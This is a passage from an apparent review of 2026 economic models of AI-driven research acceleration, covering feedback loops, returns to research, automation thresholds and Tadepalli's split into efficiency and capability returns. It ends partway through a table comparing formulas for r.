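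Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such forecasts with data from inside AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave task lengths 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times both companies' figures. This is a serious problem for forecasts based on time horizons, but the November revision relied mainly on the pace of progress at Anthropic. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, judged it much more favorably in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to 75%.

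Research taste is harder to defend as a single quantity. On the model's scale, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get about 45 times as much value from each experiment. One early reader doubted that extrapolating this far was meaningful. The model's builders replied that the model limits taste at extreme levels. They also cited a survey of 12 people, which suggested that a standard deviation is worth about as much near the top of the human range as lower down. The survey supports the scale only within the human range, which AI research taste would soon exceed in an intelligence explosion.

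Taste may also consist of skills that improve at different rates. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) separated judging which small experiments will work at large scale from judging whether a good score reflects real value. Developers can train AI on the first skill by checking the results, but the second is hard to measure. Keeping the first skill's improvement at three standard deviations a year and lowering the second's to 0.5 moved the forecast date for AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. The 0.5 figure is an assumption, but the test that had raised Lifland's estimates used tasks with verifiable answers, so it may not measure the slower skill. Halstead had suggested in August that poor judgement and alignment, rather than narrow technical ability, might hold back coding automation.

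In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepted that AI research was accelerating but disputed the last step of the forecast. An AI that is superhuman at AI research may not quickly become expert in other fields, where data can be much harder to collect. METR's report contains no evidence on that step. The AI Futures Project had itself described its model's conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

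Tadepalli also argued that more computing power for experiments was a likely cause of the acceleration at Anthropic. If AI accounted for only half of a twofold speed-up on a logarithmic scale, it would have contributed a factor of about 1.4 instead of 1.7. The filter would then select the wrong simulations and overstate both how good AI research taste already is and how fast it is improving.

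## Two economic models of 2026 with several feedback loops

Most of the estimates so far hold hardware fixed and model a single feedback loop, in which better software supplies more or better AI researchers. Two economics papers from 2026 add other loops, in which AI can help design chips and the income it earns can pay for more of them. With these loops, growth can accelerate even if r for software is below one.

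### A network of research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, each with its own version of the Jones law. AI labour links the sectors, and its quantity depends on the number of chips, the performance of each chip and the efficiency of the software. Better chips therefore increase the AI labour available for software research, and better software increases the amount available for chip design. The sectors are also linked financially, because higher output finances more chips and more research.

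An improvement can pass through several sectors before it returns to where it began, so testing each loop separately is not enough. Davidson and colleagues collect the links in a matrix. Each entry gives the percentage by which one stock, such as software, accumulates faster when another, such as computing power, grows by 1%. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the loops, and growth becomes explosive (faster than exponential) when it exceeds one.

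A simplified version of the model shows how the sectors add up. Suppose that AI performs a share f of the tasks in each sector and that human and AI tasks combine in the Cobb-Douglas form. Growth is then explosive if

f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_G r_G / s + f_Y > 1

The subscripts S, H and G stand for research on software, hardware and everything else, and f_Y is the share of tasks that AI performs in producing ordinary goods and services. The labour share of national income, s, appears because a gain in general productivity raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again.

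If AI performs all software research and nothing else, growth accelerates when r > 1. With an r of 0.8 for software, growth driven by software alone would fizzle out. But if AI also performs 5% of the tasks in hardware research, and r for hardware is 5, the total is 0.8 + (0.05 × 5) = 1.05, and growth accelerates.

### Why 13% automation could be enough

Davidson and colleagues take their estimates of returns from Bloom's study of research productivity and the 2024 study of 231 language models. They find that AI performing 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. The simplified condition also gives 13% with the weights below, which assume a labour share of 0.6.

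| Where AI performs the tasks | Weight in the condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | 5 | Record of computing power per dollar |
| Software research | 1.2 | Chosen to match the 13% threshold |
| Other research | 0.5 | Economy-wide r of 0.32, divided by 0.6 |
| Goods and services | 1 | Follows from the model |
| Total | 7.7 | 1/7.7 = 13% |

Nearly two thirds of the total comes from hardware. With these weights, automating a given share of tasks in hardware research does five times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating the same share in the production of goods. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' short account of the research, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, puts the ratio at about ten. Either way, the low threshold depends heavily on the chip record, which probably overstates the returns to chip research. Halving the hardware figure to 2.5 would raise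 the threshold to about 19%.

The 13% result reveals much less about software. After rounding, it is compatible with any r for software between about 0.9 and 1.5, which includes values on both sides of one. The additional loops make this uncertainty less important:

| What AI performs | Value that r for software must exceed |
|---|---|
| All software research | 1 |
| All software research and 5% of hardware research | 0.75 |
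| All software research and 5% of tasks everywhere else | 0.67 |

Ho and Whitfill's adjusted figure of 0.63 is just below the last threshold, so AI would have to perform about 6% of tasks elsewhere instead of 5%. Even the 6% requirement may be too high, because their adjustment assumes a fixed supply of computing power for experiments, and the hardware loop would increase that supply.

Automation also speeds up growth well before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the long-run growth rate of output. In the simplified version, the figure is about 7% of tasks. Each additional percentage point of automation has a larger effect than the last because it strengthens a loop that is already closer to sustaining itself.

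### A singularity within six years

In the simulation with the most dramatic result, AI performs all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. Davidson and colleagues stress that this illustrates a possibility, and that growth only slightly above the threshold could take many decades to reach the same point.

The Cobb-Douglas form matters a great deal because it rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important. They show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough, but then the result depends on how fast tasks are automated as well as how many already are.

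Like other models built on the Jones law, this one sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. An essay from Epoch AI calls that assumption implausible for the huge workforce that automation would create, but still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion.

The model also leaves out Ord's generation time, the time for one trip round the loop. This is harder to shorten for hardware than for software, because a better chip design is of no use until a factory makes the chips. The loop with the highest returns is therefore likely to be among the slowest. Ord also points out that a model of efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour at a given level of ability. AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, so the model may understate growth in ability.

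### Elasticities around a loop

Cunningham and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether the feedback loop in AI research is already strong enough to sustain acceleration. They build their models from elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along a loop to find its strength, and add the results if several loops lead back to the same quantity.

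For example, if algorithms become 1% more efficient, the absolute improvement per month has to increase by more than 1% for the growth rate of efficiency to rise.

- Existing knowledge helps researchers find new improvements, although these get harder to find. Let this direct effect raise the monthly improvement by 0.5%.
- Better algorithms also produce more capable AI. Let the 1% gain in efficiency raise capability by 2%, and let each 1% of capability raise the monthly improvement by 0.3%. The loop through AI then contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6%.

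The total elasticity is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so progress accelerates. If each 1% of capability raised the monthly improvement by only 0.2%, the total would be 0.9 and progress would slow. In the Jones law, the direct effect is 1 − β, and dividing the effect of the loop through AI by β puts it on the same scale as r.

For their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

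(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The return to research is the ratio λ/β, which is r before any adjustment for fixed compute. Earlier calculations assumed that doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce, which makes the other two factors multiply to one. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure those two factors instead.

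### What researchers have measured

Apart from the growth rates of efficiency, staff and chips, few of the necessary numbers exist. The main ones in their collection are these:

| Parameter | Existing evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI inference as a share of research spending | None | Companies do not publish it |
| Value of greater capability relative to more copies | An exponent of 0.15 to 0.3 | Combines two older studies of different tasks |
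| Effect of AI on staff productivity | 1.4 to 2 times for technical workers, about 4 times at Anthropic | Self-reported |
| Effect of algorithms on capability | 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency | Assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale |
| How easily labour replaces experimental compute | Contradictory estimates | Poor data on research compute |

They consider the effect of algorithms on capability the best measured of the three factors. Their measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, giving more weight to hard ones. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so one point is a little less than a month of progress.

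The effect of capability on research effort is the hardest factor to measure. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate how large it would have to be and compare that with reported productivity gains.

### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Both models set the return to research at one. This return is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In the 2024 study of language models, efficiency tripled each year, and staff and chips at AI companies have grown at roughly the same rate, so the ratio is roughly ln 3 / ln 3, or one.

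The effect of algorithms on capability comes from the relation between models' ECI scores and the compute used to train them. Increasing compute 2.7-fold, or by one log point, raises the score by about 6.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The threshold is then

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each additional ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%. When the return to research is one, this is because gaining a point through better algorithms takes an improvement of about 15%, and research effort must grow by at least as much to keep the next improvements from arriving more slowly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet this requirement, switching to it needed to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

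To estimate the actual effect, they start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with the coding agent Claude Code. They assume no speed-up at that point, because studies at the time had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's technical staff had by then reported a fourfold speed-up. Spreading that speed-up evenly over the 16 points gives 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point.

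In log points, the estimate is 0.087 and the threshold is 0.154, so the loop is 56% as strong as it would need to be. A speed-up of about twelvefold over the same 16 points would have reached the threshold. Two of the authors, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

### How easily the result changes

Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress can reverse the conclusion. The table shows the results for the other rates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with research effort still growing threefold a year.

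| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point | Speed-up needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% | 19 times |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 12 times |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 9 times |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 3 times |

If current progress is tenfold, as Epoch AI's best guess has it, the reported speed-up is already above the threshold. But research effort has probably been growing faster too, now that companies use much more AI in their own research, which would raise the threshold again. Dividing the two growth rates also assumes that they have been in balance. For Stockfish, this assumption made the estimate of r almost three times too high, and the same error here would raise the threshold to about 45%.

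The fourfold speed-up is at least as doubtful. It is the geometric mean of widely varying responses to a staff survey, which Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's tests and risks. The survey was also about a different model from Opus 4.8, whose score is the source of the 16 points.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for leaving unclear what a fourfold speed-up means. It could mean that AI is as useful as letting every employee work four hours in the space of one. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is a weaker claim because people with AI take on low-value tasks that they would otherwise skip. The essay's best guess for the stronger meaning is 1.55 times, or 2.8% per ECI point, which is below the threshold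 in every row of the table.

Even a true fourfold speed-up of staff would not quadruple research effort, since experiments also need compute. Redwood Research gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so research advances 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times as fast, or about 5% per point. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge the issue but do not correct for it. Correcting for it leaves the loop with only about 31% of the required strength. Anthropic gave labour even less weight, estimating that its overall progress would not double until the staff speed-up was about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research thought a speed-up of about fivefold would be enough to double progress.

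Later evidence makes the higher estimates of the speed-up more plausible. In November, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Under Redwood Research's formula, which also counts progress from larger training runs, that is nearly what a true fourfold speed-up of staff would produce. However, models had improved since the spring, so the November estimate does not show that the April figure was right.

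Cunningham and colleagues offer another way to check the 9%. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, the effect of capability on research effort should equal AI inference's share of spending multiplied by the exponent for greater capability, which is 0.15 to 0.3. Companies would have to spend 29% to 58% of their research budgets on running AI researchers to get 9%, and at least half to get 15%. Cunningham and colleagues thought the true share was still low. Either staff overestimated their speed-up, or the exponent is out of date, or companies were spending less on AI labour than it was worth.

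### Why the loop appears to be strengthening

The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. If the first eight points had no effect and the next eight produced the entire fourfold gain, the recent rate would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect an increase of this kind, observing that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

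Much of the evidence for the two models comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When the company compared AI and human decisions about how to proceed with research, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding also rose 100-fold. This suggests that AI is having a larger effect on total research effort, because the effect grows with the share of the work AI does.

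METR's (2026) survey of technical workers supports the direction of the effect but suggests that it is smaller. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. If the frontier rose 14 points in that time, the value of their work rose about 3% per point. Respondents expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, a smaller proportional increase than in the previous year.

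The loop could also weaken after a strong start. In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up and kept finding improvements. The curve for the agents came from a single run, so it is only weak evidence that agents exhaust the easy improvements quickly.

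Uneven progress would have a similar effect. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts." A spurt could still be large if AI later learned to improve the other process too.

### Adding chips and revenue to the loop

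At an estimated 9% per point, the software loop falls 44% short of sustaining itself. More computing power could make up the difference, since a company can use extra chips both for larger training runs and for research. Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition for this but do not calibrate it. A rough calculation is possible from their other numbers, assuming that compute supplies two thirds of research effort and ignoring the benefits of additional data. On those assumptions, the combined loops sustain themselves if each ECI point raises the money available for chips by about 4%.

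The whole economy is far from reaching this level. In a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, more than 5,000 executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over three years. If the frontier continued to gain 14 points a year, output would rise by about 0.02% for each point.

For a leading AI company, the condition looks much easier to meet. Revenue has roughly tripled each year, or about 8% per ECI point if better models explain all the growth. But investors, rather than customers, provide much of the money for chips, and revenue growth also reflects marketing and the gradual adoption of older models. A single company can buy more chips without greatly affecting their price, but factories and power supplies limit how fast the whole industry can expand. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first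 three months of 2026.

Davidson and colleagues' model requires less from the economy because it includes research on better chips, for which r has historically been about five. A small amount of automation in hardware research can therefore change the model's outcome. Cunningham and colleagues' model has no equivalent effect because money buys more computing power in it, but AI does not improve chip technology.

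The two models are easier to reconcile on software alone than the 13% threshold suggests. By August 2026, Anthropic's AI systems were doing 26% of its research and development work on their own. That is twice the threshold, but the threshold requires automation in every sector. With a weight of 1.2 for software, 26% contributes only about 0.3 to a total that has to exceed one. This matches the 31% from Cunningham and colleagues' calibration after the correction for compute, although both figures are too rough for the agreement to mean much.

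More chips would also help if the best new algorithms work only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found so many of these algorithms because companies kept making their training runs larger and rewarded whatever worked at the new scale. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

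## Tadepalli's two-part estimate: efficiency and capability

The Jones law treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible for AI research. The law implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a limited AI system could do the work of a much more capable one.

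In October 2026, Tadepalli proposed replacing r with two numbers. Efficiency returns measure how fast AI labour gets cheaper on tasks that AI can already do. Capability returns measure how fast the share of tasks that only people can do is shrinking. Software progress on fixed hardware keeps accelerating only if both exceed one. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability.

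### Two ceilings on research

In Tadepalli's model, a company has L human researchers, and its fixed stock of chips supplies AI labour equivalent to X more. AI can perform a share α of all research tasks, and people have to do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one, so extra work on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another. Total research R then has two ceilings:

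R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

The sum L + X is all the labour available. The other ceiling is the most research the company could do if AI labour were unlimited and people worked only on the tasks that AI cannot do.

Either ceiling can prevent an explosion by itself. Suppose σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, and AI can do half of the tasks but never learns the others. The company can then never do more than 5.9 times as much research as its staff could do alone, however cheap AI becomes. Because research is capped while ideas keep getting harder to find, progress eventually slows.

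Now suppose that AI can do 99% of the tasks, but each AI researcher needs so much computing power that the company's chips supply only as much labour as its human staff. AI can then at most double the company's research. If AI learned to do the remaining 1% of tasks, that limit would not rise, because the same amount of AI labour would be spread over more tasks.

Better software raises both ceilings. Let a 1% improvement in A increase AI labour by η per cent and reduce the human-only share of tasks by μ per cent. The labour ceiling eventually rises by η per cent and the other by μ/(1 − σ) per cent, and in the long run the slower of the two limits research. Allowing for duplicated effort and harder ideas gives

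efficiency returns: r_E = λη / β

capability returns: r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

The smaller of the two returns takes the place of r. It determines only the long-run outcome, because research depends on both until then. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while even if one return is below 1, but Tadepalli does not count temporary acceleration as an intelligence explosion.

If research input and technology have both grown steadily, the returns are again ratios of growth rates:

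r_E = g_ν / g_R

r_C = g_α / ((1 − σ) g_R)

Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, g_α is the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, and g_R is the growth rate of research input. So efficiency returns are the usual r, applied to inference efficiency.

### Efficiency: 0.92 divided by 0.86

Tadepalli reserves "capability" for tasks that AI could not do before. If a model starts writing better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts this as a gain in efficiency, though most people would call the model more capable. Counting better quality as efficiency implies that one excellent piece of work equals several adequate ones, which is close to the assumption that Tadepalli used Radford to criticise. Tadepalli acknowledges this but finds the assumption easier to accept within a single task than across all of AI research.

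For the efficiency rate, Tadepalli pooled four of the studies behind the language-model estimates. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) has half the weight because it alone measures the cost of running models, and the other three have a sixth each:

(1/2 × 1.17) + (1/6 × 0.99) + (1/6 × 0.92) + (1/6 × 0.09) ≈ 0.92

The 0.99 comes from the 231 language models, the 0.92 from computer vision, and the 0.09 from the part of past progress that does not depend on scale. Staff numbers at AI laboratories grew by about 0.86 log points a year, so r_E is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. At that value, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the loop.

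Tadepalli also averaged the uncertainties of the four studies, which gives a 95% interval of 0.42 to 2.02 for the efficiency rate and 0.45 to 2.52 for r_E. This method ignores the disagreement between the studies. One of them estimates the rate at 0.09, but a rate that low has almost no probability under the pooled distribution. The interval should probably be wider, but the probability that r_E exceeds one would hardly change. If each study were right with a probability equal to its weight, it would be about 57%, compared with 56% in Tadepalli's simulation.

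Other choices of input move the central estimate much further:

| Change | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|
| None | 1.07 |
| Use only the running-cost study | 1.36 |
| Leave out the 0.09 | 1.26 |
| Count compute for experiments as a research input | 0.80 |
| Use Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain each year | 2.7 |

Epoch AI's best guess, 2.30 log points a year, lies outside Tadepalli's 95% interval.

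The model also assumes that AI is equally efficient at every task it can do, including tasks it has only just learned. But new tasks may require the newest models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year as models grew larger and reasoned at greater length. If so, the falling cost of reaching a fixed test score would overstate how much labour a stock of chips can supply on new tasks.

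### Capability: from task lengths to 3.45

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each one, but published only totals. Tadepalli therefore infers the share of tasks that only humans can do from METR's time horizon, which here means the length of task that AI completes half the time.

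The method assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The amount of work a longer horizon automates therefore depends on how much research time goes into long tasks. For tasks longer than four hours, Tadepalli assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). Every doubling of the horizon then automates the same fraction of the remaining work, which is 60% with the tail index k at 1.31.

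The calculation needs four numbers besides the growth of research input:

- METR's horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is 1.93 log points a year.
- Software accounts for 0.46 of that growth. Algorithms improved by an estimated 1.27 log points a year while training compute grew by 1.50, and 1.27/(1.27 + 1.50) is 0.46. The rest would stop if hardware were fixed.
- The tail index of 1.31 comes from the time people took to complete METR's test tasks.
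- The substitution elasticity of 0.61 is the default in GATE. Tadepalli notes that nobody has estimated it for AI research.

Together they give

r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. Doubling cumulative research reduces the human-only share of tasks by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the ceiling on research 11-fold. Actual research would rise that much only if there were enough AI labour to reach the ceiling.

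Tadepalli's simulation gives a much lower median of 2.01, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The median is lower because the central values for k and σ are well above the middle of their ranges (0.52 to 1.87 for k and zero to 0.83 for σ).

| Change | Capability returns |
|---|---|
| None | 3.45 |
| Use the slower horizon trend since 2019 | 2.3 |
| Fit the tail from one hour instead of four (k = 0.52) | 1.4 |
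| Allow no substitution between tasks (σ = 0) | 1.3 |
| Fit the tail from one hour and allow no substitution | 0.5 |

None of these changes brings the estimate below one by itself, but some combinations do.

### Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations

Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times and recorded which returns exceeded one:

| | Capability returns above one | Capability returns below one |
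|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns above one | 49% | 7% |
| Efficiency returns below one | 37% | 7% |

Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the draws. The lower of the two returns had a median of 0.99, with a 95% interval of 0.44 to 2.21.

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an explosion, because those ranges do not reflect how likely each value is. The data are also noisy and describe past AI development. All the efficiency studies end before the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that Cotra and Denain analysed.

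The simulation also simplifies by drawing its inputs independently. Faster algorithmic progress would raise both the efficiency rate and software's share of horizon growth, so the two conditions should hold together more often than they do in the simulation. This could raise the 49% only slightly, because efficiency returns exceed one in 56% of draws.

To find which input matters most, Tadepalli scored each draw as one for an explosion and zero otherwise, then calculated how much of the variance in that score would disappear if one input were known exactly. Knowing the efficiency rate would remove 45% of it. Knowing the growth of research input would remove 11%, and knowing any one of the other four inputs would remove 2% or less. Knowing all five inputs other than the efficiency rate would remove 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how the efficiency rate combines with those five.

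The tail index and the substitution elasticity are poorly known, but they have little effect on the result because capability returns usually exceed one anyway. The efficiency rate matters far more. An explosion occurs in none of the draws with efficiency rates in the slowest fifth and in 85% of those with rates in the fastest fifth, which includes Epoch AI's best guess.

Tadepalli concludes that a policymaker who wants to prevent an explosion should slow efficiency progress first. Reducing efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough at the central estimate, however fast capability improved, but the upper end of the interval would require a 60% reduction. Pretraining loss, which OpenAI proposed as a basis for shared limits, does not measure how much compute a model needs to run, so limiting loss alone would not directly restrict the quantity that matters most in Tadepalli's model.

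### Few long tasks to measure

The capability estimate relies on a curve fitted to very few long tasks. Tadepalli used 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing. Only 15 took more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR (2026) warned that its whole suite contained only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take staff days. The estimate therefore extrapolates across the range of task lengths that AI is now automating.

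A shortage of long tasks probably makes k too high, because the tail of the task-length distribution looks thinner than it is. METR also designed its tasks to test AI, so their lengths may not match how researchers divide their time, which may include projects lasting months. Better data may be slow to arrive, since the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

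Tadepalli's formula uses only the growth rate of the time horizon, which is better established than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and other uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons changed much more.

But equal multiples of task length may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the rapid growth since 2023 may reflect models moving through this easier range. If so, 1.93 is too high for longer tasks.

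Performance in real work may also improve more slowly than benchmark scores. Naam reports that the task length OpenAI measured in its own research grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. With Tadepalli's other central values, capability returns would fall below one if the horizon took longer than about 15 months to double.

Anthropic's published totals allow a rough check of Tadepalli's calculation. Over the five months to August 2026, the share of the company's research left to people fell from 99% to 74%, a rate of 0.70 log points a year. The corresponding rate in Tadepalli's calculation is 2.5, before removing the effect of compute. Replacing 2.5 with 0.70 and leaving the other inputs unchanged gives capability returns of about 0.95.

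Two observations from one company are weak evidence, and the human share might shrink faster later. In METR's tests, tasks of up to four hours make up 26% of total working time. If Anthropic's research had the same mix, its AI systems had only just reached the point where the Pareto tail begins. Tadepalli's figures then imply that the human share should fall from 74% to about 26% by January 2027 if recent trends in software and compute continue.

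### Experiments, dates and judgement

The model uses compute only to run AI researchers, so its estimates don't account for a shortage of compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting results influenced the range for σ, but those results measure substitution between staff and experimental compute, so they are only indirect evidence about substitution between research tasks.

Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for fixed experimental compute would reduce efficiency returns to (0.92/1.15) × 1/3, or about 0.27. Davidson and Houlden's smaller reductions would reduce them to 0.45.

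The growth rates also come from different periods. If research staff grew more slowly before ChatGPT, dividing the older efficiency growth rates by the rapid staff growth of recent years makes the returns look too low. The returns could also look too high, because Tadepalli uses staff growth to represent all research input, assuming that AI did little of the work during the period. That assumption is less accurate for the most recent data because AI's contribution has grown.

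Superhuman judgement also adds little in the model. An AI that chose experiments far better than any person would count only as more efficient at that one task, and because tasks are complements, doing one task very well cannot make up for slow progress on the others. The AI Futures Project makes the opposite assumption, multiplying the value of every experiment by research taste. If better judgement does improve all research, an explosion could occur even if Tadepalli's conditions are not met.

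In Tadepalli's model, people still do some tasks however advanced AI becomes. If AI learned to do every task, the ceiling set by human work would disappear and efficiency returns alone would decide the outcome. These returns exceed one in 56% of the simulations, but Tadepalli says that analysing full automation would require a different model.

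## Different quantities under one name

Tadepalli replaced r with two numbers. Even papers that keep a single number use different formulas for it, measure different kinds of software progress and count different things as research. Anyone who compares their values without converting them can be wrong about which is higher, and sometimes about which side of the threshold a value is on.

### Six formulas for one pair of exponents

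Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, and AI systems supply all the research labour on fixed hardware. Epoch AI's researchers would divide λ by β and get an r of 1.2, so progress accelerates. Davidson and Houlden would first multiply λ by α, labour's share of research input, because compute for experiments is fixed too. With their α of 0.5, r is 0.6 and progress slows.

Their own central estimates, a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.25, give a median r of 1.2, which corresponds to 2.4 in Epoch AI's notation. They also use r for Epoch AI's computer vision estimate of 1.4, before making any allowance for compute. The first and last numbers in their chain of adjustments are therefore different quantities.

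Bloom and his colleagues report β, assuming that λ equals one. If research and its results grow steadily, their figure is β/λ, the inverse of r, so progress accelerates when it is below one. An r of about 1.2 corresponds to 0.83 on their scale. Their estimate of 3.1 for the American economy corresponds to an r of about 0.32, which is a very low return, but it would be a very high return if 3.1 were read as an r.

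Ord uses r for the exponent on A once AI supplies the research labour. Under the Jones law, dA/dt is then proportional to A^(1 + λ − β), so the exponent is 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues' total elasticity is also 1.1 (0.5 from existing knowledge and 0.6 from AI labour) if a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to research effort. Their calibration implies that such a gain adds only about 0.56%, which would lower the total to 0.84.

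Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a "recursive reproduction number", χa/σ. Here a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, and χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system. The denominator, σ, is how quickly further progress gets harder. If capability is the logarithm of A and the Jones law holds, a equals λ and σ equals β. The ratio is then 1.2 if the whole gain survives and 0.6 if half of it does. (Burtsev also uses the letters r, λ and β, but for other quantities.)

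| Source | Formula | Value at λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | Progress accelerates if the value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | λ/β | 1.2 | Above 1 |
| Davidson and Houlden | λα/β | 0.6 | Above 1 |
| Bloom and colleagues | β/λ | 0.83 | Below 1 |
| Ord | 1 + λ − β | 1.1 | Above 1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 − β + (λ × response of research effort to efficiency) | 1.1, or 0.84 with their calibration | Above 1 |
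| Burtsev | χa/σ | 1.2, or 0.6 if half the gain survives | Above 1 |

Epoch AI's ratio and Ord's exponent are always on the same side of one, because

exponent = 1 + β(r − 1)

When r is not one, r and the exponent can differ widely. For the American economy, with λ at one and β at 3.1, r is 0.32 but the exponent is −1.1. For Stockfish, r is 0.825 and the exponent is 0.92. Converting one into the other requires a value for β, but most of the data determine only the ratio λ/β.

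The exponent also determines how much less time each doubling of software takes than the last, which the ratio alone does not. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% less time. Halving both would leave r at 1.2 but lower the exponent to 1.05, and each doubling would take only about 3% less time.

### The output that the loop needs

Most estimates of r measure something other than inference efficiency, the output that determines how many AI researchers can run on a fixed amount of hardware. Comparing these estimates with the threshold of one requires a further assumption.

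A conversion factor makes this assumption explicit. Let c be the number of doublings of research input that result from one doubling of the measured output. Research input is then proportional to A^c, and progress accelerates if

c × λ/β > 1

The measured ratio has to exceed 1/c instead of one, where c is a factor such as the labour share of 0.5 in Davidson and Houlden's formula or the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. The next table does not account for any shortage of compute for experiments.

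| Measured output | Assumption | c | Ratio needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference efficiency | AI can already do all the research | 1 | 1 |
| Training efficiency | The gain makes training and running equally cheaper | 1 | 1 |
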